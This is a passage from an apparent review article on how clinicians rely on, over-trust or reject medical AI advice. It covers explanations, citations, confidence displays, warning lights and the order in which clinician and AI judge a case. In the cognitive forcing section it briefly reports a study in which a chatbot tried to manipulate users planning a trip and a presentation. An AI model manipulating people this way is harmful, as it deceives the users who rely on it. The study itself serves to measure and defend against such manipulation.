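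Yan and colleagues compared agentic AI with non-agentic AI. An agentic system can use tools such as literature searches, medical calculators and image analysis while it works on a case. Physicians could see which tools the system had used and what it had found. The non-agentic system was the same model, OpenAI's o3, without tools. The physicians ranked the final answers of both systems and of an older model, GPT-4o, by how willing they would be to adopt them.

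The researchers counted an answer as trusted only if it ranked first. The approximate totals below follow from the percentages they report.

| | Agentic AI | Non-agentic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | About 110 | About 70 |
| Correct answers that physicians distrusted | 5 (4.6%) | 37 (52.9%) |
| Wrong answers | About 205 | About 245 |
| Wrong answers that physicians trusted | 49 (23.9%) | 67 (27.4%) |

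The apparently very large gap in distrust of correct answers is based on only five and 37 answers, and the ranking method exaggerates it. Only one answer could come first in each case, so if both systems gave the same correct answer, the method counted at least one as distrusted. The agentic system came first in 154 cases and the non-agentic system in 101, so the non-agentic system lost more of these comparisons, even though a physician might have considered its second-place answer acceptable.

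The agentic system was also right more often, so the physicians may have preferred it partly because its answers were better, rather than because they could see it using tools. Its accuracy was only about 35% on these cases, even though the systems could give up to five answers and another AI model counted a response as correct if it included the reference answer.

The study measured trust and involved no patient care. Because the physicians did not record their own diagnoses, the results can't show whether following the AI would have improved their decisions. The experiment suggests that physicians may prefer a system that shows its tools and findings, but the 4.6% and 52.9% figures are not estimates of how often clinicians reject correct outputs.

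### Professional autonomy and colleagues' opinions

A clinician may resist an AI system because using it seems to reduce their control over decisions, or because respected colleagues avoid it. *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (Khumalo and Alaqra, 2026) reports interviews with 18 cancer-care professionals and one expert in medical AI development. Clinician autonomy and relationships with colleagues were both themes in the interviews. The study also found that people's intention to adopt AI depended partly on social influence, meaning their sense that people important to them think they should use the system.

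Clinicians may ignore an AI output that seems right because acting on it would mean disagreeing with a colleague. For example, if an output contradicts a senior doctor's diagnosis, a junior doctor who follows it has to challenge that colleague in front of the team. The junior doctor may stay silent instead, which can look like distrust of the AI.

The interviews don't show how often this happens. Most participants were using, evaluating or exploring AI, and they largely accepted it. They also worried about over-reliance, and support from colleagues could encourage people to follow wrong outputs as well as correct ones.

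Clinicians can ignore good advice without feeling that AI threatens their autonomy. According to Agweyu and colleagues, a separate evaluation found that Kenyan officers saw AI Consult as an aid that preserved their autonomy and their relationship with patients. In the trial, officers fully followed only about a fifth of the reviewed red alerts.

### Could physicians make strong AI perform worse?

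In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that, for cognitive tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatment, AI working alone may soon provide better care than physicians who use AI. Medical Economics reports their prediction that autonomous AI could be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They argue that if AI becomes consistently better than physicians at a task, physicians who try to correct its errors will introduce more errors than they remove.

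Whether that happens depends on how well physicians choose when to override the AI. For a yes-or-no question where both kinds of error do equal harm, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. In the earlier invented example, the AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases and the clinician in 80. They disagree in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of those.

| How the clinician handles disagreements | AI errors corrected | New errors introduced | Final accuracy |
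|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides the AI | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Overrides in ten cases, without being able to tell who is right | About 3 | About 7 | About 86% |
| Overrides in ten cases and often recognises AI errors | 6 | 4 | 92% |
| Always overrides the AI | 8 | 18 | 80% |

A clinician who can't tell whether they or the AI is right will be more accurate with the AI than without it, but less accurate than the AI alone. The same study can therefore find that AI helps clinicians and that clinicians reduce the AI's accuracy.

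The JAMA essay cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 human-AI experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved results when people alone did better than the AI alone, but when the AI alone did better, adding a person made its results worse. The essay also cites an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone.

They also rely on studies that compare AI with physicians directly:

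| Task | AI | Physicians | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a medical history in 159 simulated consultations | 85% favourable ratings | 50% | Actors played the patients |
| Ranking the correct diagnosis first in complex cases | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 cases | Physicians saw only a subset of the cases |
| Diagnosing 56 difficult cases | About four times as many correct | – | Physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet |
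| Reaching the best insulin dose | Median of 15 days | More than 56 days | One narrow task |

The insulin trial is especially relevant because it involved real patients, but a system that adjusts one drug within known limits has a much simpler task than a doctor facing an undiagnosed illness. Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, also have financial interests in medical AI. Neal runs Curai Health, and Vinod has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

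### Selected tasks and missing context

Critics object that the evidence covers selected tasks and too little real patient care. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, as saying that "physicians have to be in the loop", but this doesn't show that physicians improve the results. Whyte makes a stronger objection in TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, where he notes that many of the studies were simulations, lacked blinding or did not support the essay's conclusion. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) points out that most comparisons of physicians and AI use simulated or written cases. Emanuel responds that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the essay predicts what AI will do in the next four years.

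In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*, Ranji argues that better performance on a task does not necessarily mean better care. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which notes improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. This is a good reason to demand trials that measure patients' outcomes. But the trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't refute the main claim of the essay by Emanuel and his co-authors. They could even argue that patients might have done better if officers had followed more of the red alerts. Without anyone to intervene, however, the 42 alerts that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate would also have taken effect.

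AI may also lack important information about the patient. Wachter, a physician, agreed that AI will often outperform doctors when given a curated set of facts, but argued that patients often don't know which facts matter, so a physician has to ask. He cited an Oxford study in which AI made much worse diagnoses when laypeople described a case than when it received a written summary. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler that sets out their disagreement with him.

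Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that those laypeople were passing on somebody else's symptoms. One read that a patient had the worst headache of their life and told the AI about a "bad headache". A real patient, they argue, would have reported the pain accurately. The criticism is fair, but some real patients also play down their symptoms or forget important details. Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite simulated consultations, but these don't show how accurately real patients report their symptoms, because actors know the case they are supposed to describe.

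In a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits, an AI system questioned each patient through an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient, but the physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This challenges the idea that AI does well only on facts that a doctor has prepared. However, the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations. If they overlooked good advice rather than considering and rejecting it, a better display might improve their decisions without removing them from the process.

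Wachter now agrees that AI will eventually learn to pick out the important facts in a messy case. He still disagrees about how much physicians contribute beyond diagnosing and choosing treatment, and about whether patients will continue to value that contribution.

### Accountability and patients' preferences

Some physicians argue that a person should remain responsible however accurate AI becomes. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises an article by Parsons and Rodman, who say that AI can't take over the duties of weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and answering for the outcome. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports that the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society similarly say physicians remain responsible for decisions that reflect patients' goals and preferences.

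Physicians can take responsibility for following an AI output, just as they can for following a laboratory result, so accountability alone is not a reason to override AI more often. If their overrides usually make care worse, being accountable for them is a reason to override less.

The argument about patients' circumstances is stronger because those circumstances can change which decision is right. Suppose an AI system recommends the drug that works best on average, but the patient would rather accept a slightly higher risk of illness than the drug's side effects. A physician who prescribes something else is respecting the patient's preference. A study that compares each prescription with a guideline would count that override as an error.

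## How explanations, citations and confidence signals change reliance

Many AI systems give clinicians a heat map, a written explanation, a list of sources or a confidence figure along with the answer. These additions should help clinicians tell correct outputs from wrong ones. A display that does this raises both RAIR (how often clinicians replace their own wrong answer with a correct AI one) and RSR (how often they keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong). A display that only makes the AI more convincing raises RAIR but lowers RSR.

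The difference matters most when the AI system performs worse than expected. Take an invented set of 100 disagreements in which either the clinician or the AI is right:

| | RAIR | RSR | Right answers if the AI is right in 70 | Right answers if the AI is right in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 50% | 70% | 56 | 62 |
| Display that makes every output more convincing | 70% | 50% | 64 | 58 |
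| Display that helps clinicians spot errors | 70% | 80% | 73 | 76 |

Both displays improve accuracy with the better AI system, so measuring only accuracy would make both look useful. With the worse system, clinicians who see the merely convincing display do worse than those who see no display.

### Heat maps and other image explanations

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's answer. It can expose an error if the system has relied on something irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of an X-ray. But if the system has misclassified a harmless scar as a tumour, the heat map will highlight the scar, which is where a radiologist would expect the evidence to be, so the map won't reveal the error.

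In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether image explanations protect clinicians from a biased AI system, one that makes systematic errors. In the study, 457 clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw biased outputs with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. Because the fall reflects both the biased advice and the explanations, it shows that the explanations failed to protect clinicians, not that they did harm.

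Image explanations may also add little when the AI is usually right. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. The last increase was not statistically significant. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which image explanations made radiologists quicker to accept both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

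Clinicians want AI to explain its diagnoses. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that this is important. The physicians preferred a box around the suspicious area combined with a written report. Half of them trusted false AI diagnoses across the types of explanation tested. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but this does not show that they could tell when the system was wrong.

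### Written explanations for doctors and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that compared written explanations with other displays. It tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin conditions. Nature Medicine published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

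Each participant judged 12 images and saw one of four displays:

- the AI's prediction with a confidence figure
- a heat map
- similar images with the same diagnosis
- an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse images

Lay people looked at 12 images of moles and decided whether each was a melanoma or harmless. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on ten. Without AI, participants were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how much accuracy changed with each display, in percentage points.

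| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge it. The written explanation did better overall than the plain prediction because the AI was right five times in six. On these figures, it would do worse if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

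In one case, the AI classified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma. The written explanation matched the mole's irregular shape, border and colour to the standard warning signs of melanoma. These explanations rarely invented features but often cited signs that were only partly present. A lay reader could see that the mole was indeed uneven and take this as confirmation of melanoma.

The physicians had a harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for each image without a medical history. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases, and AI raised this by about 21 percentage points on average. The increase was 25.8 points with the plain prediction and 17.7 points with the written explanation. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, MIT) describes clinicians as performing best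 with only the prediction, but the difference between these two displays was not statistically significant.

Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, but the physicians also had few correct answers to lose. If they were right 11.5% of the time on the roughly 380 cases where the AI was wrong, they had only about 44 correct answers, or 11 per display. Accuracy also would not change if a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

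The physicians also made limited use of correct predictions. With AI, their first diagnosis was right in about a third of cases, so they must have failed to put the correct diagnosis first in more than half of the cases where the AI predicted it. Their resistance to the AI's errors may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to adopt its answers.

The researchers also gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. One of the measures behind this comparison is doubtful because it counted participants as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Each participant saw so few wrong predictions that a physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a 74% chance of being counted as deferential.

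Written explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI, and the improvement held even when the AI was wrong. This could help patients if doctors who feel unsure ask a specialist, but the experiment didn't offer that option.

### Reasoning steps and lists of diagnoses

An explanation that shows each step of its reasoning gives a clinician more to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

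| GPT-4 output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Share of wrong GPT-4 diagnoses that radiologists also gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

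Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4 was also more accurate in this format, especially when compared with the first diagnosis on its lists. In cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format changed whether GPT-4 was right. The reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that used all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. The explanations may therefore have helped radiologists, but the 12.2-point difference probably overstates how much.

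GPT-4's reasoning did not clearly help radiologists reject its errors. They gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 about as often when they saw its reasoning as when they saw a single diagnosis. The radiologists did not record an answer before seeing GPT-4's, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated from the study. Some of them would have made the same mistakes without AI.

Readers may catch an error if the explanation contradicts itself, but they don't have this clue when a wrong explanation is consistent. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on AI answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce reliance on wrong answers. The study did not include clinicians.

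The results for the list are surprising, since doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. In three of the 20 cases, GPT-4's list contained the correct diagnosis below first place, but radiologists usually gave the wrong diagnosis at the top. Perhaps the alternatives made the list look thorough, or radiologists relied on the ranking to choose. The cases GPT-4 got wrong also differed between formats, so some of the gap could reflect which cases were harder.

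A list of fixed length also says nothing about how uncertain the system is. GPT-4 listed five diagnoses whether the case was obvious or baffling. A method called conformal prediction instead varies the length of the list so that it contains the correct diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 90%:

1. Developers collect past cases with a known diagnosis and record the score that the AI system gave the correct diagnosis in each.
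2. They find the cut-off that about 90% of those scores reach.
3. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis whose score reaches the cut-off.

The list might contain one diagnosis for a typical rash and six for an unusual one, so the clinician can see that the unusual case needs more tests. But the 90% holds only on average, and only if new patients resemble past ones. If four in five cases are routine and the list includes the right diagnosis in 95% of them, the overall rate would still be 90% even if the list included it in only 70% of the unusual cases. The radiologists' preference for the top of the list also suggests that the order could matter, even if the list is reliable.

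### Citations

Citations should let clinicians check an answer more directly, by reading the source to see whether it supports the answer. The experiment by Chanda and colleagues tested how 46 physicians used them. The AI system, CORA, searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook and based its answers on the passages it found. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, giving 736 decisions.

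Physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians switched to CORA's correct answer in 64.3% of cases where they had first been wrong (relative AI reliance, RAIR), and kept their own correct answer in 64.6% of cases where CORA was wrong (relative self-reliance, RSR). They followed correct answers more often than wrong ones, but still often rejected correct answers and accepted wrong ones.

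Both measures depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| | Citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept own answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

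When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, RAIR was 43 percentage points higher and RSR was 57 points lower. Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one, compared with two of 25 when none did. A passage can seem to support a wrong answer when it covers the right disease or drug but omits the fact that settles the question. For example, if the question is about a pregnant patient with a skin disease, a passage might recommend a drug for that disease without mentioning that it is unsafe in pregnancy.

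Apparent support was still some evidence that CORA was right. In the disagreements counted in the table, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when a citation seemed supportive and in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. Physicians reacted more strongly than this difference justified. Without apparent support, they rejected 33 of CORA's 50 correct answers. With it, they changed 93 answers from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong.

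More reliance would therefore have raised average accuracy in this experiment. The counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, five percentage points more than the physicians who used it. But accepting every answer would be a bad policy if the system were weaker, or if the errors physicians had been catching were the most dangerous ones.

The results don't prove that citations caused the changes, because the researchers did not randomise which answers seemed well supported. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already believed the answer may have read the passages more generously. The researchers reminded them at each rating to judge support separately from correctness, but this may not have been enough. Chanda and colleagues cite another experiment in which citations increased non-experts' trust in AI answers even when the citations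 were selected at random. That makes a causal effect more plausible, although people who say they trust an answer may not change a medical decision because of it.

The figures for wrong answers are also imprecise. The 34.8% comes from 23 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%, while the interval for the 92.0% is 79% to 100%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

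The physicians had answered each question before seeing CORA's answer, and no comparison group reconsidered the questions without it, so some of the 11.8-point gain could have come from taking a second look. Physicians also changed six correct answers to wrong ones even though CORA had agreed with them, so wrong AI advice can't explain all 23 changes from right to wrong.

In some ways, the experiment made the citations easier to check than they would be in a clinic. The system highlighted the relevant sentences, and physicians had to rate every passage, whereas a busy doctor might never open the source. The researchers also used only questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, which it did for 45.5% of the wider set. But they hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook and asked physicians not to look anything up. In practice, a respected guideline's name could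 make a wrong answer more persuasive, but a doctor could also read the rest of the guideline and find the mistake.

Chanda and colleagues suggest warning physicians when the search finds weak evidence, showing them whether a passage proves the answer or only covers the same subject, and requiring a check before a physician changes an answer. They did not test these changes. A fair test would vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately, so that some physicians saw a wrong answer with a convincing citation and others saw the same answer with no citation.

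### Confidence figures

A calibrated confidence figure matches how often the system is right, whereas a calibrated risk score matches how often patients have the disease. A system can report high confidence in its estimate that a patient's risk of sepsis is only 30%.

Suppose an AI system reads 100 scans and gives a calibrated confidence of 95% for 60 of them and 60% for the other 40. It is right on 57 of the first group and 24 of the second, or 81 in total. A radiologist is right on 80% of the first group and 75% of the second, or 78 in total. If the radiologist follows the AI when its confidence is high and relies on their own reading when it is low, they will get 87 right.

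To be useful, a confidence score has to be more than calibrated on average. It has to be higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones, and the difference has to appear in the cases where the clinician needs help. A system that is right on 81% of scans would be calibrated on average if it showed 81% for every scan, but a radiologist could not use that score to tell which outputs were more likely to be wrong.

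There is little direct evidence on how confidence figures affect clinicians. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, physicians improved most with the plain display, which included the AI's confidence. But no group saw the prediction without the confidence figure, so the experiment can't show whether the figure contributed to the improvement.

### A traffic light for AI advice

After finding in an earlier trial that wrong ChatGPT advice lowered physicians' scores, Qazi and colleagues tested a warning display in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without the display. Each physician again diagnosed six written cases, but this time both groups received three recommendations with deliberate errors.

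The display stated ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. It also showed a rating and a coloured light to indicate how far to trust the particular recommendation, based on the average confidence of three language models. The Kenyan assistant's coloured signals instead marked how serious a problem with the patient's care was.

The trial's registration sets out the rules for the colours:

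| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's stated accuracy |
| Orange | Above ChatGPT's stated accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Physicians who saw the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be large or barely noticeable. The trial also can't separate the effects of the display's two parts, the stated accuracy and the light. The stated accuracy was the same for every case, so it could make physicians more cautious in general, but only the light could help them identify which recommendations were wrong.

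The registered aim was to improve performance on cases with flawed recommendations, but the 7.6 points are an average over all six cases. Very different effects on flawed and correct recommendations would produce the same average:

| Possible effect of the display | Three flawed recommendations | Three correct recommendations | Average gain in the trial | Average gain if one in ten recommendations is flawed |
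|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only with errors | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| Helps with errors but causes doubt about correct advice | +20.2 | −5.0 | +7.6 | −2.5 |
| Helps equally with both | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |

In the second row, a display that helped in the trial would make care worse in a clinic, because physicians would have far more correct recommendations to doubt. The third row is also possible, since a green light could encourage a physician to adopt a correct recommendation. A separate result for correct recommendations would show whether the display reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

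### When the signal is wrong

A warning light can also be wrong, and physicians who rely on it may check less carefully than those without one. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong. Physicians without a light catch 40 of the errors. With a light, they catch 80% of the errors marked red but only 10% of the others.

| | Errors marked red | Errors caught | Errors missed |
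|---|---|---|---|
| No light | – | 40 | 60 |
| Light that detects most errors | 80 | 66 | 34 |
| Light that detects few errors | 30 | 31 | 69 |

The better light nearly halves the number of missed errors, while the worse one increases it. If the light also turns red for 10% of the 900 correct recommendations, physicians will see 90 false warnings, and some may reject good advice because of them.

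How well a light would work in practice depends on whether the rating models can recognise mistakes the AI makes on its own. In the trial, researchers planted the errors, so a model that knew the correct diagnosis could have noticed the change. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, similar models may make the same one and express high confidence in it. The trial's registration lists the rating models as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so GPT-5.1 both gave the advice and rated it. A trial with natural errors would be a harder and more useful test.

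Some uncertainty signals can point in the wrong direction. *PolypSAM-Open* describes software that outlines polyps, growths in the bowel, during colonoscopy. The researchers tested whether a standard version could flag surgical instruments as unlike the polyps it was trained on. Its AUROC was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, so it tended to rate the instruments as more familiar than real polyps. It could also draw a neat outline around an instrument, giving the doctor no hint of a problem. The researchers developed a separate warning for unfamiliar images, but this needs testing on the kinds of mistakes it is supposed to catch.

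A stated accuracy can also go out of date if the system gets worse, for example because the hospital buys a new scanner. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, the AI's reliability declined during the experiment. Afterwards, only six of 48 participants reported the decline without being prompted, and 18 did when asked directly about changes. Their trust had fallen slightly, so some may have sensed a problem without identifying it. If the screen had still shown the original accuracy, the decline could have been even harder to notice.

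## Whether the clinician or the AI judges first

Clinicians can see an AI output before they form an opinion or only after they record one. They can anchor on whichever comes first, the output or their own opinion, so the order may affect whether they accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones.

A hospital can arrange the two judgements in four main ways:

| Sequence | Steps | Error it tends to prevent | Error it invites |
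|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The clinician reads the AI output, then assesses the patient and decides | Under-reliance, because the clinician has no earlier answer to defend | Over-reliance, because the output shapes the clinician's first hypothesis |
| Clinician first | The clinician records a judgement, sees the AI output, then keeps or changes the answer | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Both independently | Neither sees the other's answer until both are complete, then the clinician compares them | Over-reliance, and false agreement | Under-reliance, if clinicians settle disagreements in their own favour |
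| AI in selected cases | The output appears only on request or under a set condition | Under-reliance caused by alert fatigue | Omission errors, if clinicians take silence as reassurance |

The entries about errors are mostly predictions from research on anchoring and alerts, and only some have direct support.

### A randomised trial of the order

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having the AI judge first with having the clinician judge first. The trial included 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, of whom 39 were residents (doctors still in specialist training). They had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they gave up to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Physician graders scored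 each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from.

The AI system was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted each case into the system at the start and could use its suggestions while writing their answers. The 43 in the clinician-first group answered with conventional resources, such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and kept or revised what they had written.

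The system also compared the two opinions in a table that listed each diagnosis, showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it, and summarised the evidence for and against it. Physicians could then discuss the case with the system. The table was optional in the AI-first group. In the clinician-first group it was meant to appear automatically, but the system left it out in 10% of cases.

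| | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 146 | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 146 | 82% |
| AI first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% baseline comes from the clinician-first group's answers before they saw the AI output, so their gain of 6.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) includes any benefit of considering the case a second time. The AI-first group scored 9.9 points above that baseline (4.7 to 15), but this compares different physicians.

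The AI-first group scored three points higher overall than the clinician-first group, but this difference could easily be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it needs confirmation.

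Recording an answer first did not fully protect physicians from bad advice. In the clinician-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after physicians saw the AI output, but fell in 8%.

The trial provides no evidence that having the clinician judge first produces better answers when the AI is strong. But the AI alone scored 12 points higher than physicians without it, so any sequence that made physicians follow it more would probably have raised their scores. The main argument for judging first is that it protects against wrong AI outputs, and the researchers did not plant errors to test this.

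### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing adds a step to the workflow that makes clinicians think before accepting an output, such as recording their own diagnosis first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. Older examples include using checklists, pausing to reconsider a diagnosis, and being required to rule out an alternative.

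Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They argued that people rarely examine each AI suggestion and instead form a general impression of whether the system is good. In their experiment, 199 lay people looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI system suggested what to replace and was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

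The researchers tested three forcing steps. Participants either answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button if they wanted it. For comparison, other participants immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, in some cases with a confidence figure, and others had no AI. The results for choosing the ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
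|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing steps reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, since people still did much worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. The steps also barely changed overall accuracy. These figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with a forcing step and 72% without one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise interprets the experiment as showing that forcing steps reduce reliance on both correct and wrong outputs.

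Users also disliked the effort and rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less and want to use it less. The forcing steps were more helpful to people who enjoy demanding mental work, so the people most likely to accept suggestions without thinking may benefit least.

Evidence from medical decisions is less encouraging. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) cites a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues, which predates current AI systems and found that forcing strategies did not reduce bias in diagnosis.

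A forcing step may also add little to a simpler warning. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. They followed 71.7% of its recommendations without a warning and 53.7% with a warning at the right moment. Requiring a written response to the warning had no detectable extra benefit, but with only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small one.

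### Clinicians who keep their first answer

When clinicians judge first, under-reliance on the AI seems to be a larger problem than over-reliance. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six simulation studies in which more than 300 medical professionals assessed knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy images. Participants always gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In most of the studies, the researchers set the simulated AI to be right about 80% of the time.

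When the AI contradicted them, participants kept their own answer in 72% of cases. The researchers call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", and conclude that disuse was more common and did more damage. The paper gives two slightly different sets of pooled results, but both imply that participants accepted only about a third of the advice that would have corrected them (RAIR) and resisted more than 80% of the wrong advice they received when their first answer was right (RSR).

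These averages combine very different results. RAIR was only about one in seven for the knee scans, but roughly three-quarters for the spinal X-rays, where seven specialists each read 12 images. Average accuracy across the six studies rose by 3.5 percentage points according to the paper's results section, but by two according to its abstract. It rose even in two studies where the AI was less accurate than the average participant, perhaps because seeing a different opinion made participants look again.

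Cabitza and colleagues also propose a single score for appropriate reliance. It averaged 28%, which they class as poor. The score probably makes reliance look worse than it was, because when a clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as a success only if the clinician then becomes more confident. A clinician who was already correctly certain therefore lowers the score.

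The studies had no AI-first group, so they can't show that judging first caused participants to reject good advice. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment also judged first, and they too had high RSR and low RAIR. Both findings fit the idea that people defend an answer once they have given it, but clinicians might reject much of the same advice even if they saw it first.

In *Nothing works without the doctor*, Samhammer, Roller and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 physicians who had tested an AI system that predicts complications after a kidney transplant. A large proportion preferred to make their own assessment before consulting it. One physician worried that otherwise "one becomes so lazy in thinking", although checking the AI afterwards meant extra work. Another used the prediction from the start and found that it saved effort.

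The physicians' preference did not help them benefit from the system, which predicted rejection of the new kidney better than they did. Their AUROC was 0.64 without it and 0.63 with it. One physician described ignoring predictions that seemed absurd.

### When the clinician's view changes the AI's answer

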